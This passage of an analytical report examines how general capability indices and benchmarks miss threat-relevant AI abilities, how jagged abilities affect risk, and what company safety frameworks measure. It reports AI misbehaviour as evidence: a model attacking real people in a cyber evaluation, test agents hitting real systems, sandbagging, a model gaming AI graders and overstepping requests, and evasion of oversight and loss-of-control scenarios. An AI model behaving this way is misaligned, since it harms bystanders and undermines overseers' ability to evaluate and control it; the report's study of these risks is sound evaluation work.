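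### Lists that are wrong or incomplete

An evaluator who follows Irregular's rule can check only the sets of requirements that someone has written down, so better tests can't help with a route that nobody has listed. Searching for alternative routes, including those that use substitutes or help from other systems, reduces this problem, but no search can show that the list is complete. Clearing a system therefore means only that it lacks the abilities for the known routes.

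A list can also include an ability that the task doesn't require. Prunty and colleagues warn that people describe what a task demands of a human, while an AI system might do the task differently. They suggest that human programmers rely heavily on planning and practised skills, whereas AI systems often write code by matching statistical patterns.

Wrongly listing an ability as required is especially dangerous because evaluators will then judge a system that lacks it to be incapable of the task, even if the system can do the task without it. Evaluators can check for this mistake by testing systems that lack the ability on a safe simulation of the whole task. If any of them succeeds, the ability isn't necessary for the approach that system used. If they all fail, the ability may still be unnecessary, since they could have failed for another reason.

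Leaving an ability off the list matters less when predicting ordinary performance than in a threat model, where one missing ability or route to harm could completely change the conclusion. Six of ADeLe's dimensions predicted success almost as well as the full set, partly because demanding questions tend to require many abilities at once.

### A general index as an alarm

A general index can help with lists that are out of date or incomplete, because it may rise when many untested abilities have improved. A developer could repeat the full set of threat tests whenever a model scored five points higher on the index than the last model tested. At the rate Epoch AI found, 14 points a year, the tests would be repeated about every four months.

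A steady index doesn't justify skipping tests, since it may miss a gain in a narrow skill such as hacking. New tools, new permissions or further training should also trigger tests.

The ADeLe Team also points out that the scale of an index such as the ECI can shift as researchers add models and benchmarks, so a developer should recalculate the old and new models' scores together. The team adds that statistical factors come from differences between models, so an ability that nearly every model lacks won't form a factor, and the index may not change when the first model acquires it.

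### False alarms and false reassurance

A false alarm can delay a useful product and waste evaluators' time, and people may start to ignore the tests if false alarms are frequent. False reassurance can lead people to deploy a dangerous system. This won't always cause harm, but the loss could be irreversible and far larger than the loss from a false alarm.

How cautious evaluators should be depends on how much worse it is to clear a system that has all the required abilities than to raise a false alarm about one that doesn't. Suppose they test 10 systems that have all three required abilities and 50 that lack exactly one. Each test has a 10% chance of missing an ability that is present, independently of the other tests, and never reports one that is absent. If one negative result is enough to clear a system, the evaluators will wrongly clear 2.7 of the 10 capable systems on average and raise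 no false alarms. If they require two negative results, they will wrongly clear only 0.3 on average but raise about 40 false alarms.

The stricter rule for clearing a system is worthwhile if wrongly clearing a capable one does more than about 17 times as much harm as a false alarm. The ratio is probably much higher for a threat that could kill thousands of people. For a minor harm, it may be lower, and the extra alarms might not be justified.

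The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response to it. Another week of testing is much less disruptive than cancelling a release, so a weak warning can justify more tests even when it doesn't justify restricting the system.

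## Threat-relevant abilities that general indices leave out

A rise in a general index is a good reason to repeat threat tests if the index measures the abilities a threat requires, or if those abilities tend to improve as the index rises. Two well-known indices measure few of these abilities directly. The evidence that the unmeasured abilities improve as index scores rise is much stronger for some than for others.

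### What two current indices measure

Of the 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI lists for the ECI, eight are mathematics tests, and four of those are versions of FrontierMath. About a dozen are older tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge. Most of the rest cover programming, science, puzzles and games, or office work on a computer. Only two, Cybench and ExploitBench, are clearly about cybersecurity. A model needs only four benchmark scores to get an ECI score, so it can get one without taking either cybersecurity test.

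The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that compares AI models, combines nine tests. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, knowledge work, coding and science each get a quarter of the weight, and factual recall and expert-level exam questions share the last quarter. The document mentions security in only one test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which counts for 10% of the index. The test's 66 command-line tasks also cover software engineering, system administration, data processing and model training. If the five areas had equal shares of the test, a model that went from failing every security task to passing them all would gain 2 points out of 100 on the index.

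The table below sorts the tests roughly, by their main purpose.

| Ability in threat models | ECI | Artificial Analysis index | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | two of 59 benchmarks | part of one test | partial |
| Acquiring resources and operating independently | long software tasks, freelance projects | business projects and workflows | indirect |
| Planning against opponents | chess puzzles and other games | none | indirect |
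| Hands-on biology | written science questions | life-science tasks at a computer | indirect |
| Situational awareness | none | admitting when it lacks an answer | barely touched |
| Persuasion | none | none | absent |
| Deception | none | none | absent |
| Coordinating with other AI systems | none | none | absent |

An indirect measure can be only distantly related to the ability that matters. For example, a model that completes freelance projects can do paid work, but to fund itself that way it would also have to find clients, open an account, get past identity checks and keep the money.

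The longest projects in the Artificial Analysis index simulate several weeks of business work, but the model does each task in a separate run without its own earlier work. Later tasks may come with standard files that every model receives. This makes the scores easier to compare, because an early mistake doesn't carry over into later tasks. An agent trying to keep control of computers for a month would have to deal with the consequences of its early mistakes.

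Biology has a similar problem. Nineteen of the 70 tasks in the index's main science test are in the life sciences, and they make up about 4% of the index's total weight. The model does them all by typing commands, so they can test how well it analyses data but not whether it could help someone keep a cell culture alive.

Part of the gap comes from how the index is built. Epoch AI needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out tests with Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head contests, as in chess. Such contests are a natural way to test persuasion or planning against an opponent, since the result depends on the opponent. An index can still include Elo-rated tests. Artificial Analysis includes one by freezing each model's rating when the model joins the index and rescaling it.

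Some scoring rules also mix disposition with capability. In one of the Artificial Analysis tests, where models automate office workflows, a model gets zero for a task if it breaks any guardrail, however many objectives it meets. In a coding test, it gets zero if a scanner finds that it looked up the solution. These rules make sense for a company choosing a model for office work. But a model that is very good at getting around restrictions, as OpenAI's agents were in 2026, could lose points for using the skill that makes it dangerous.

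### An audit of older benchmarks

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies named in the European Union's Code of Practice. They chose five benchmarks from those reported in the public documentation of five large developers and added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, for a total of 194,955 questions.

Experts labelled 597 of the questions according to which of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities each one tested. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and the one that agreed most with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

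| Capability | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber skill | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The three abilities with no questions are central to losing control of an AI system. Prandi and colleagues count 844 questions as relevant to loss of control, or 0.4% of the total, but this overstates the coverage. The count includes 813 questions labelled as testing misalignment, most of which ask about ethical theories and come from philosophy exams. Without them, 31 questions remain, about one in 6,300 of the total.

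Only 0.3% of the questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive anyone. The reported coverage of harmful manipulation is much higher, at 88.2%, because it includes every question about bias or hallucination (making up false information), and the judge treated most of the factual questions in MMLU, a large general-knowledge test, as tests of hallucination. I would therefore not take the 88.2% as evidence that developers can measure manipulation.

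Prandi and colleagues' audit left out coding and mathematics tests, and also SecureBio, a benchmark that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported using, so its count of 17 weapons questions understates even the testing that developers had made public. The labels for rare abilities are also hard to trust, because a sample of 597 questions had only about a one in ten chance of including any of the 31 cyber questions. The judge also appears to have mislabelled Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions. It labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, exactly as many as it labelled as testing hallucination.

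That mistake makes coverage look better than it was, however, and nobody designed these six benchmarks to test whether a model could hide from its overseers, so the zeros are probably close to correct for this collection. One zero is already out of date for general indices, since the ECI now includes PostTrainBench, which tests whether a model can train other models. Neither index includes a test of evading oversight or self-replication.

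### Abilities that rise with general scores

A missing ability matters less if it reliably improves along with the ones an index measures. According to Prandi and colleagues, Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that general capability and scale often explain high scores on safety benchmarks. They called the problem "safetywashing" because a developer could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. The same pattern can help someone assessing risk, because if scores on a test of a dangerous ability mostly rise with general capability, a general score predicts them fairly well.

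Later results suggest this holds for several technical abilities. In its 2025 trends report, AISI found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Models had also begun to complete cyber tasks that typically require ten years of experience, whereas in 2023 they had managed only apprentice-level ones. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour had risen from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%.

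Cyber skill has since improved faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or about sixfold in a year. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about sevenfold in a year, so the two abilities have improved at similar rates.

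Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than AISI's cyber trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because the test was becoming too easy. Only six of the test's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

These trends are good evidence that a much more capable future model will also be better at hacking. Because they come from comparing models from different years, they are weaker evidence about which of two current models is better at hacking, so an evaluator still has to test both.

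### Abilities that depend more on training

Persuasion seems to follow general capability less closely. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* gives the best evidence, from experiments in which people discussed political issues with AI models.

 

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a tenfold increase in model scale made models 1.59 percentage points more persuasive, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.13. At that rate, a model 100 times larger would be about 3.2 points more persuasive.

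Larger models are reliably more persuasive, but post-training (the training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text) could easily have a bigger effect than size. Two models of the same size could therefore differ more in persuasiveness than a small model and one ten times larger. A developer could also make a model much more persuasive without making it larger, and its score on a general index might hardly change.

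The experiment doesn't establish how persuasion relates to an index such as the ECI, because post-training can raise a general score as well as model size. Changing someone's view on a political issue is also different from getting an employee to share a password. Still, the result is a good reason to test persuasion again after new training, even if the general score has barely changed.

Learning from experience is another ability that may lag behind. To keep control of computers, an agent has to learn from what defenders do. In EBR-bench, one of the newer tests in the ECI, models play a complex board game repeatedly. The results suggest that AI struggles to learn from experience, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The ECI does include this ability, but as one benchmark among 59, so a sudden improvement might not change the overall score much.

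Situational awareness is harder to classify because a model's actions can contradict its answers. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an AISI cyber evaluation in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. When they recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real. It also often attacked in cases where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

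In those cases, the model would have scored well on direct questions about its situation, but a test of its behaviour might have suggested that it didn't understand it. A single score for situational awareness could hide this difference, and there is little reason to expect a general index to predict either result well. There is less evidence about deception. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers typically test whether models can help with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but only some also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine control.

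### Why the gaps persist

Persuasion is harder to score automatically than mathematics because a conversation has no answer key for a computer to check against. Evaluators can use another AI model as a judge, as Artificial Analysis does for the quality of business reports. The judge can rate how convincing an argument looks, but that rating doesn't show whether the argument would convince a particular person.

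Measuring how persuasive a model is requires human participants, often many. Suppose that people's answers on a 100-point opinion scale have a standard deviation of 25. Researchers would then need about 3,900 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.59-point difference between two models at the usual 5% significance level. Testing all 264 models in the ECI would take more than a million people. Better experimental designs would reduce this number, but a persuasion test would still cost far more than a set of exam questions. Studies of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work are slow because they also need human participants.

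Other tests are dangerous to publish, because a realistic question about making a weapon, printed with its answer, could help someone make one. Developers often use substitutes such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, whose questions cover related knowledge. Evaluators can also keep the tests private, but then outsiders can't easily check the results or add them to an index. AISI shared its results mainly with governments and AI companies until it published its trends report.

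Running a realistic test can be dangerous too. AISI gave agents internet access during cyber tests because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents used that access against real systems (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work about two months later, after adding real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Such controls are needed, but they may also make a test less like a real attack.

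Even a well-designed test can understate a model's ability if the evaluator doesn't bring out the model's best performance. To compare models over time, AISI limits them to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per task in its main cyber test. It allows up to 100 million in its simulated network attacks and expects performance to improve further with more. Newer models benefit most from extra tokens, so the 2.5 million limit hides some of the progress between models as well as some of each model's ability. General indices make a similar compromise, since they need the same conditions for every model.

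Finally, a model may believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. It could then hold back, known as sandbagging, and its score would be too low. It could also act more boldly than it would elsewhere because it believes that nothing is at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Whatever the model believes, carrying out an attack in a realistic simulation shows that it has the skill.

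### Indices for a single domain

One partial remedy is to build a separate index for each dangerous domain, as Epoch AI does for cybersecurity. Its indices for mathematics and software engineering use only benchmarks already in the ECI.

These indices use the same scale as the ECI. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with an overall score of 160. An evaluator can therefore see whether a model is unusually strong in one domain and notice a sudden jump.

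The scale also has a serious drawback because Epoch AI adjusts each domain's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the ECI. A cyber index built this way can't show whether hacking has improved faster than general capability over several years, which is one of the main things a risk analyst wants to know. AISI's task lengths are better for this purpose because they can be interpreted without reference to the ECI.

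A domain index needs benchmarks to combine. Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in a domain. To build a persuasion index under this rule, it would first have to find suitable tests, as it did for cybersecurity.

An index's weights also matter. Artificial Analysis publishes indices for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, and its *Capability Indexes Methodology* explains that each one weights abilities by how often they appear in that field's work. This is sensible for an employer, but frequency is a poor guide to importance in a threat model, where an agent's whole plan could depend on an identity check it has to pass only once.

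Evaluators can test several abilities in one long task instead of combining separate scores. In AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network, so a serious weakness at any essential step can stop it. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the networks were small and had no active defenders, and the model started with a way in. AISI is adding active defences, which would make the simulations a much better test of planning against opponents.

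Tests of specific abilities can also provide direct evidence where a general index gives only a rough indication. On cyber tasks, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) address the wider set of risks in the EU's Code of Practice in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They grouped 19 public benchmarks under four headings: weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They then tested 18 models on 1,188 questions, each reworded in several ways and placed in a simulated work setting. Scores, where higher means safer behaviour, fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted only a model's worst response to each question instead of its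 average.

This gives manipulation and loss of control much more attention than the six benchmarks in Bench-2-CoP did, but it mainly measures how models behave rather than what they can do. To take capability into account, Emmerson and colleagues let users combine the safety score, s, with a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, c:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w.

The user chooses the weight w, from 0 to 1. With w = 0.5, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets √(80 × 40), or about 57. If its capability score were 30, it would get about 75 and look considerably safer.

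That difference could be misleading, because c comes from an index that doesn't test persuasion or evading oversight. A model with modest office and coding skills could be extremely persuasive and still get the higher rating. For cyber offence, a user could replace c with a cyber index score converted to the same scale. Neither Epoch AI nor Artificial Analysis offers a comparable index for manipulation or loss of control.

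## Do uneven abilities raise or lower the risk?

A model that is extremely persuasive but mediocre at everything else could be dangerous because of that one ability, or fairly harmless because it can do so little with its persuasiveness. Morris and colleagues make versions of both arguments.

### Specialists that need people

A very jagged system may be a specialist. Morris and colleagues argue that it would lack the broad competence to carry out plans across several domains without human help. They also expect people to oversee such a system more closely. For both reasons, they think it arguably poses less risk of loss of control than a smooth system.

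Ordinary weaknesses can seriously limit an AI system's independence. Toner describes an experiment in which Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small office shop in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, but it sold metal objects at a loss and sometimes told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, it said only that it would consider the offer. A system with such poor business judgment would struggle to pay for its own computing power, however well it wrote code. The example illustrates the argument but is not evidence about today's models, which are much better.

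If AI systems depend on people, those people also have chances to intervene. Toner expects that people and AI may keep working together for a long time, and considers this a good sign for AI control, which uses other AI systems to monitor and restrict a powerful model in case it is misaligned.

This protection is weakest when the harm depends on people trusting the AI. The scenario where an AI gains power as a company's adviser requires people to stay in charge and follow its advice. Toner asked an audience at an AI conference who used AI for advice on important things in their work or lives, and nearly everyone raised a hand. If AI stays too uneven to run organisations itself, leaders may rely on its advice for longer.

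### Spikes, blind spots and the Golem Problem

The argument that uneven abilities raise the risk starts with harms that need only one outstanding ability, or that need others only at levels the system already has. Misuse is often like this because a human attacker can supply whatever the AI lacks.

A spike in one ability can also arrive before anyone has prepared for it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a sudden improvement in finding software flaws, which could expose power grids or banks before their defences catch up. An average score barely shows such a jump. If a model gains 40 points in one of 20 abilities and stays the same in the rest, its mean rises by only 2 points.

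People may make the problem worse by trusting the system too much. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a model do brilliantly in one area may overestimate how well it does elsewhere. For example, a company might let an agent that writes excellent code run its servers, even though the agent is bad at recognising when a command could do lasting damage.

A related danger has been called the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. A system with superhuman ability in a narrow domain may lack the common sense to use it safely. It might pursue a narrowly defined objective without anticipating the consequences, and so cause an accident.

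OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra may be a mild case. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model with very high intelligence and very low wisdom. It solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and often does more than the user asked. It is also very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's judgement, though Mowshowitz reports that most other feedback was negative too.

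Mowshowitz also considers the model misaligned, which would be a problem with its disposition rather than its abilities. Such a model can work out what people want but chases a high grade anyway. Better judgement would fix a model's inability to work out what people want, but it could make a misaligned model more dangerous by helping it avoid getting caught.

Judgement is an exception to the rule that a missing ability can only make a system less dangerous. A system with poor judgement is more likely to cause accidents, though it is less likely to succeed at a patient takeover because its carelessness will probably alert the people trying to stop it.

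### The disagreement is about which threats need several abilities

Leaving judgement aside, if a system becomes much better at one thing, such as hacking, and keeps all its other abilities, the risk can only rise or stay the same, because the improvement doesn't remove any way of causing harm. Unevenness can lower the risk only in comparison with a system that has the same average score and more even abilities.

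Suppose systems' scores on three abilities are independent and normally distributed. One threat requires a score of at least 60 in each ability, and another requires at least 95 in any one. The table shows the chance that a system meets each requirement.

| Average score | Standard deviation | At least 60 in all three | At least 95 in any one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5 | 93% | almost 0% |
| 70 | 20 | 33% | 28% |
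| 50 | 5 | 0.001% | almost 0% |
| 50 | 20 | 3% | 4% |

When the average is 70, wider variation makes the first threat much less likely and the second much more likely. Whether unevenness is reassuring or alarming therefore depends on which threat one thinks most catastrophes resemble.

When the average is only 50, wider variation makes both threats more likely. Systems with even scores almost always fall short in every ability, while a few uneven ones happen to be strong in all three. So even when a threat needs several abilities, unevenness lowers the risk in this example only if the average is above the required level.

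Morris and colleagues can hold parts of both positions without contradiction because the positions concern different harms. Their reassuring argument is about loss of control, where the AI has to do most of the work itself. Their warnings are mainly about misuse, accidents and attacks that come before defences are ready. They don't expect every spike in ability to be dangerous, since they think complex attacks need several skills.

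Nobody knows for certain which threats belong in which group. A weakness that nobody measures may even be preventing a threat, and nobody would then notice when a new model no longer had that weakness.

### The last missing ability

When a threat requires several abilities, a small improvement in the one a system lacks can make a large difference to the risk. Suppose a threat requires a score of at least 60 in each of three abilities, and a system improves from (90, 90, 55) to (90, 90, 61). Its mean rises by only two points, from 78.3 to 80.3, but it now meets all three requirements. If it had instead improved to (100, 100, 55), its mean would have risen by 6.7 points and it would still fall short on the third ability.

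A strict cut-off exaggerates how sudden the change is, since a system doesn't go from hopeless to reliable at exactly 60. Suppose instead that the chance of completing each step is σ((s − 60)/5), where s is the score on the ability that step needs and σ is the S-shaped curve used earlier. A score of 60 then gives a 50% chance. If the three steps are independent, the system's chance of completing the whole route still roughly doubles, from 27% to 55%, when the mean score rises by two points.

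The uneven system is also more dangerous than an even one that only just meets the requirements. A system that scores 61 in all three abilities has a 17% chance of completing the route, while the uneven system, with scores of 90, 90 and 61, has a 55% chance. Once its one weakness no longer holds it back, the uneven system can use two abilities that far exceed what the route requires.

Unlike the mean, a profile shows an evaluator that only one ability is missing, which one it is, and how far it is below the required level. If the third score has been rising by two points a month, the evaluator can expect it to reach 60 in about two and a half months. The developer could use that time to test for this ability more often, restrict the system's access, or strengthen whatever defence the ability would defeat.

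The evaluator shouldn't wait for the score to reach 60, because the test may understate the ability and a new tool could remove the weakness all at once.

The jaggedness index would be a confusing warning here. Morris and colleagues suggest that a large change in the index may be an early sign of safety concerns. In this example, the standard deviation of the three scores falls from 16.5 to 13.7 as the system completes the set, so its abilities become more even just as it becomes more dangerous. An improvement in a weak but harmless ability could produce the same fall.

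### Why the gaps might last

Whether a missing ability offers lasting protection depends on how soon AI systems acquire it. Examples make it easier to judge Toner's reasons, outlined earlier, for expecting unevenness to last.

Training works best where a computer can check the answer. Planning a child's summer isn't intellectually demanding, but a parent has to weigh up camps, reviews and friends' plans, and there is no obvious way for a computer to score the result.

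Some work also depends on context that is hard to give to a model. A codebase is already text, but a colleague of Toner's at Georgetown University manages finances through several awkward computer systems, with guidance that is scattered and partly out of date. The colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception and be on good enough terms with them that they will help.

Opponents are a third source of unevenness. Nobody is trying to make the AI fail when a scientist uses it for research, but a company that offers an AI agent to the public has to worry about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Military users face even more determined adversaries.

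Finally, AI may improve more slowly at physical work than at mental work, and the two are hard to separate. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts for his equipment, finds out why they don't quite work, and builds new ones. An experienced colleague could advise him over a video call, a "cognitive" task by some definitions. But that advice would draw on decades of hands-on work, and Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI without that experience doing as well.

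These reasons apply more to some threats than to others. Hacking is easy to check, because a break-in either works or doesn't, and most of the context is already on computers. Keeping control for months while defenders respond is harder to check, depends more on context that isn't on computers, and involves opponents. Physical work matters most for biological weapons. If Toner is right, AI should become good at hacking early, and at long-term deception and laboratory work later.

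The opposing view is that the gaps will close once AI can automate AI research, because AI could then work on whatever it was still bad at. Toner disagrees with people who assume this, but says they might be right.

Morris and colleagues suggest how unevenness could speed this up. Engineering work holds back much AI research, so a model that is excellent at coding could accelerate it even if the model had few good research ideas. A model that was very good at scheduling experiments and making programs run efficiently could also let researchers do more with the same computers. The effect would depend on whether the model's strengths matched the bottlenecks in research. It would probably be much smaller for physical skills, since faster research doesn't speed up physical processes such as the growth of a cell culture.

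### How one gap closed in 2026

The recent history of ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test of these views. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of simple games on a coloured grid. Players start without knowing the rules or the goal, so they have to explore, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there.

A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes:

level score = (human actions/model's actions)².

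A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The formula also gives a small bonus for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more, so a player who completed only the easy first level of every game, at human efficiency, would score about 7% overall. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best of the four leading models tested scored 0.5%.

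The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score that high. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

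| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

These scores are from the foundation's semi-private games, and the November figures come from Mowshowitz. In eight months, the best models went from almost complete failure to a perfect score, much faster than the four-axis forecasts of fluid intelligence might have suggested.

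The gains included efficiency, which the benchmark's makers had expected to remain a difference between people and AI. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels with the adapted setup. It wrote notes on each game's rules in a shorthand it had invented and used them to plan its moves.

Part of the original gap came from the test setup. OpenAI found that the standard setup deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no further training.

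ARC Prize defended its standard setup as a fair way to compare models from different companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now reports results from both the standard and adapted setups. The standard score is useful for ranking models, but risk assessors should pay more attention to the adapted score, because OpenAI already uses the same two settings in its own products.

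Some models still score far lower on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier benchmark of static puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% and 7.78%. A very high score on one test of abstract reasoning was therefore a poor guide to performance on a closely related test.

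A system can also acquire this ability without being a leading general model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. The competition used a different set of private games, so the score isn't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's. Still, the result is another reason not to assume that a model will gain a missing ability only when its general score is high.

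### What this evidence says about the remaining gaps

The rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence against treating a current weakness as permanent, but much weaker evidence against Toner's argument, because the benchmark has almost none of the features she expects to cause trouble. A computer can check whether a player has won, the whole game fits on a grid, nobody is trying to trick the player, and there is no physical work. ARC Prize itself says the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

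We also can't tell from the scores how the gap closed. Better models and better ways of tracking what had happened in a game helped, and automated research may have helped too. To support the view that AI research will fill every gap, we would want to see similarly fast progress on a task that is hard to check or involves capable opponents.

Results on other tasks fit Toner's view somewhat better. AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra's scores as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office workflows. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) likewise expected the model to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended work. But the three scores aren't directly comparable because they have no common human baseline.

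Gaps can also reopen. Mowshowitz writes that people had thought models no longer struggled to understand what users wanted, until GPT-6.2 Astra. The jaggedness index fell between the two Gemini models in the earlier example, but the next model won't necessarily be smoother still.

The gaps seem most likely to close at very different speeds, starting with computer work whose results can be checked. This is a problem for anyone relying on a weakness for safety. Deceiving people over a long period may be one of the last abilities to arrive, largely because success is hard to check, but that also makes it one of the hardest to test. Evaluators could easily find out only after AI systems have gained the ability.

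### Advancing protective uses early

Toner compares the transition to the mixing of hot and cold fluids. The fluids eventually reach the same temperature, but turbulent patches of hot and cold can last for a long time. Even if AI ends up better than people at everything, the order in which its abilities arrive could determine who gains power and what harm occurs along the way.

If AI progress is uneven, protective abilities could arrive well after dangerous ones. Toner therefore argues for developing protective uses now, including AI that helps with safety research, biodefence and cyberdefence, in the hope that these become some of AI's strengths. Waiting for better AI before putting much effort into protective uses might make sense if all abilities improved together.

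Defence can also require every one of several steps to succeed. An attacker may need to find and exploit only one flaw, while a defender has to find the flaws, write fixes, check that the fixes don't break anything, and install them on every affected machine. If AI raises the number of flaws found from 100 to 1,000 a month, but an organisation can still install only 150 fixes a month, it will fall behind by 850 fixes a month, even though it has the same AI as its attackers.

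Some protective work could also help attackers, since a model trained to find flaws for defenders can find them for attackers too. It is therefore safest to start with steps that attackers don't need, such as testing and installing fixes or detecting intruders. For biological threats, the equivalent might be detecting outbreaks and producing vaccines faster.

Better tools will help only if people use them. Toner expects organisations that can change their processes quickly to have an advantage, especially new ones without old habits and systems. Criminal groups may be more like this than hospitals or power companies, so defenders may need to start adopting protective AI before the matching threat is fully developed. Morris and colleagues suggest tracking which abilities are improving fastest, and this could help governments decide what infrastructure to strengthen first.

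## What safety frameworks and laws measure now

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities. Laws, reports on the pace of progress, and recent proposals to slow AI development more often use a single number.

### Company thresholds

A capability threshold in a safety framework is a level of ability at which the company says a model needs stronger safeguards.

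| Framework | Areas with their own thresholds |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, automated research, sabotage |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, instrumental reasoning |

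A model can reach any of these thresholds regardless of its scores in the other areas. The companies don't all track the same areas. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the April 2025 version of its framework, and DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own five months later.

OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity already has the AND/OR form. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, including by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". We can restate these as two sufficient sets:

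- finding a way into a reasonably well-defended network, moving through it, reaching the objective and recovering from failed steps, all without human help
- finding useful flaws and exploiting them, also without human help

OpenAI describes what a model would achieve and leaves evaluators to work out which abilities that requires. This matters for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, whose skill at exploiting known flaws was better established than its skill at finding new ones, because a high score for exploitation covers only half of the second set.

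DeepMind's instrumental reasoning thresholds require two abilities together, situational awareness and stealth. A model reaches the first level if it can work out and use details of its deployment, and get around basic oversight, well enough that DeepMind can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on both a system's abilities and its circumstances. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if they also have a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and for subterfuge.

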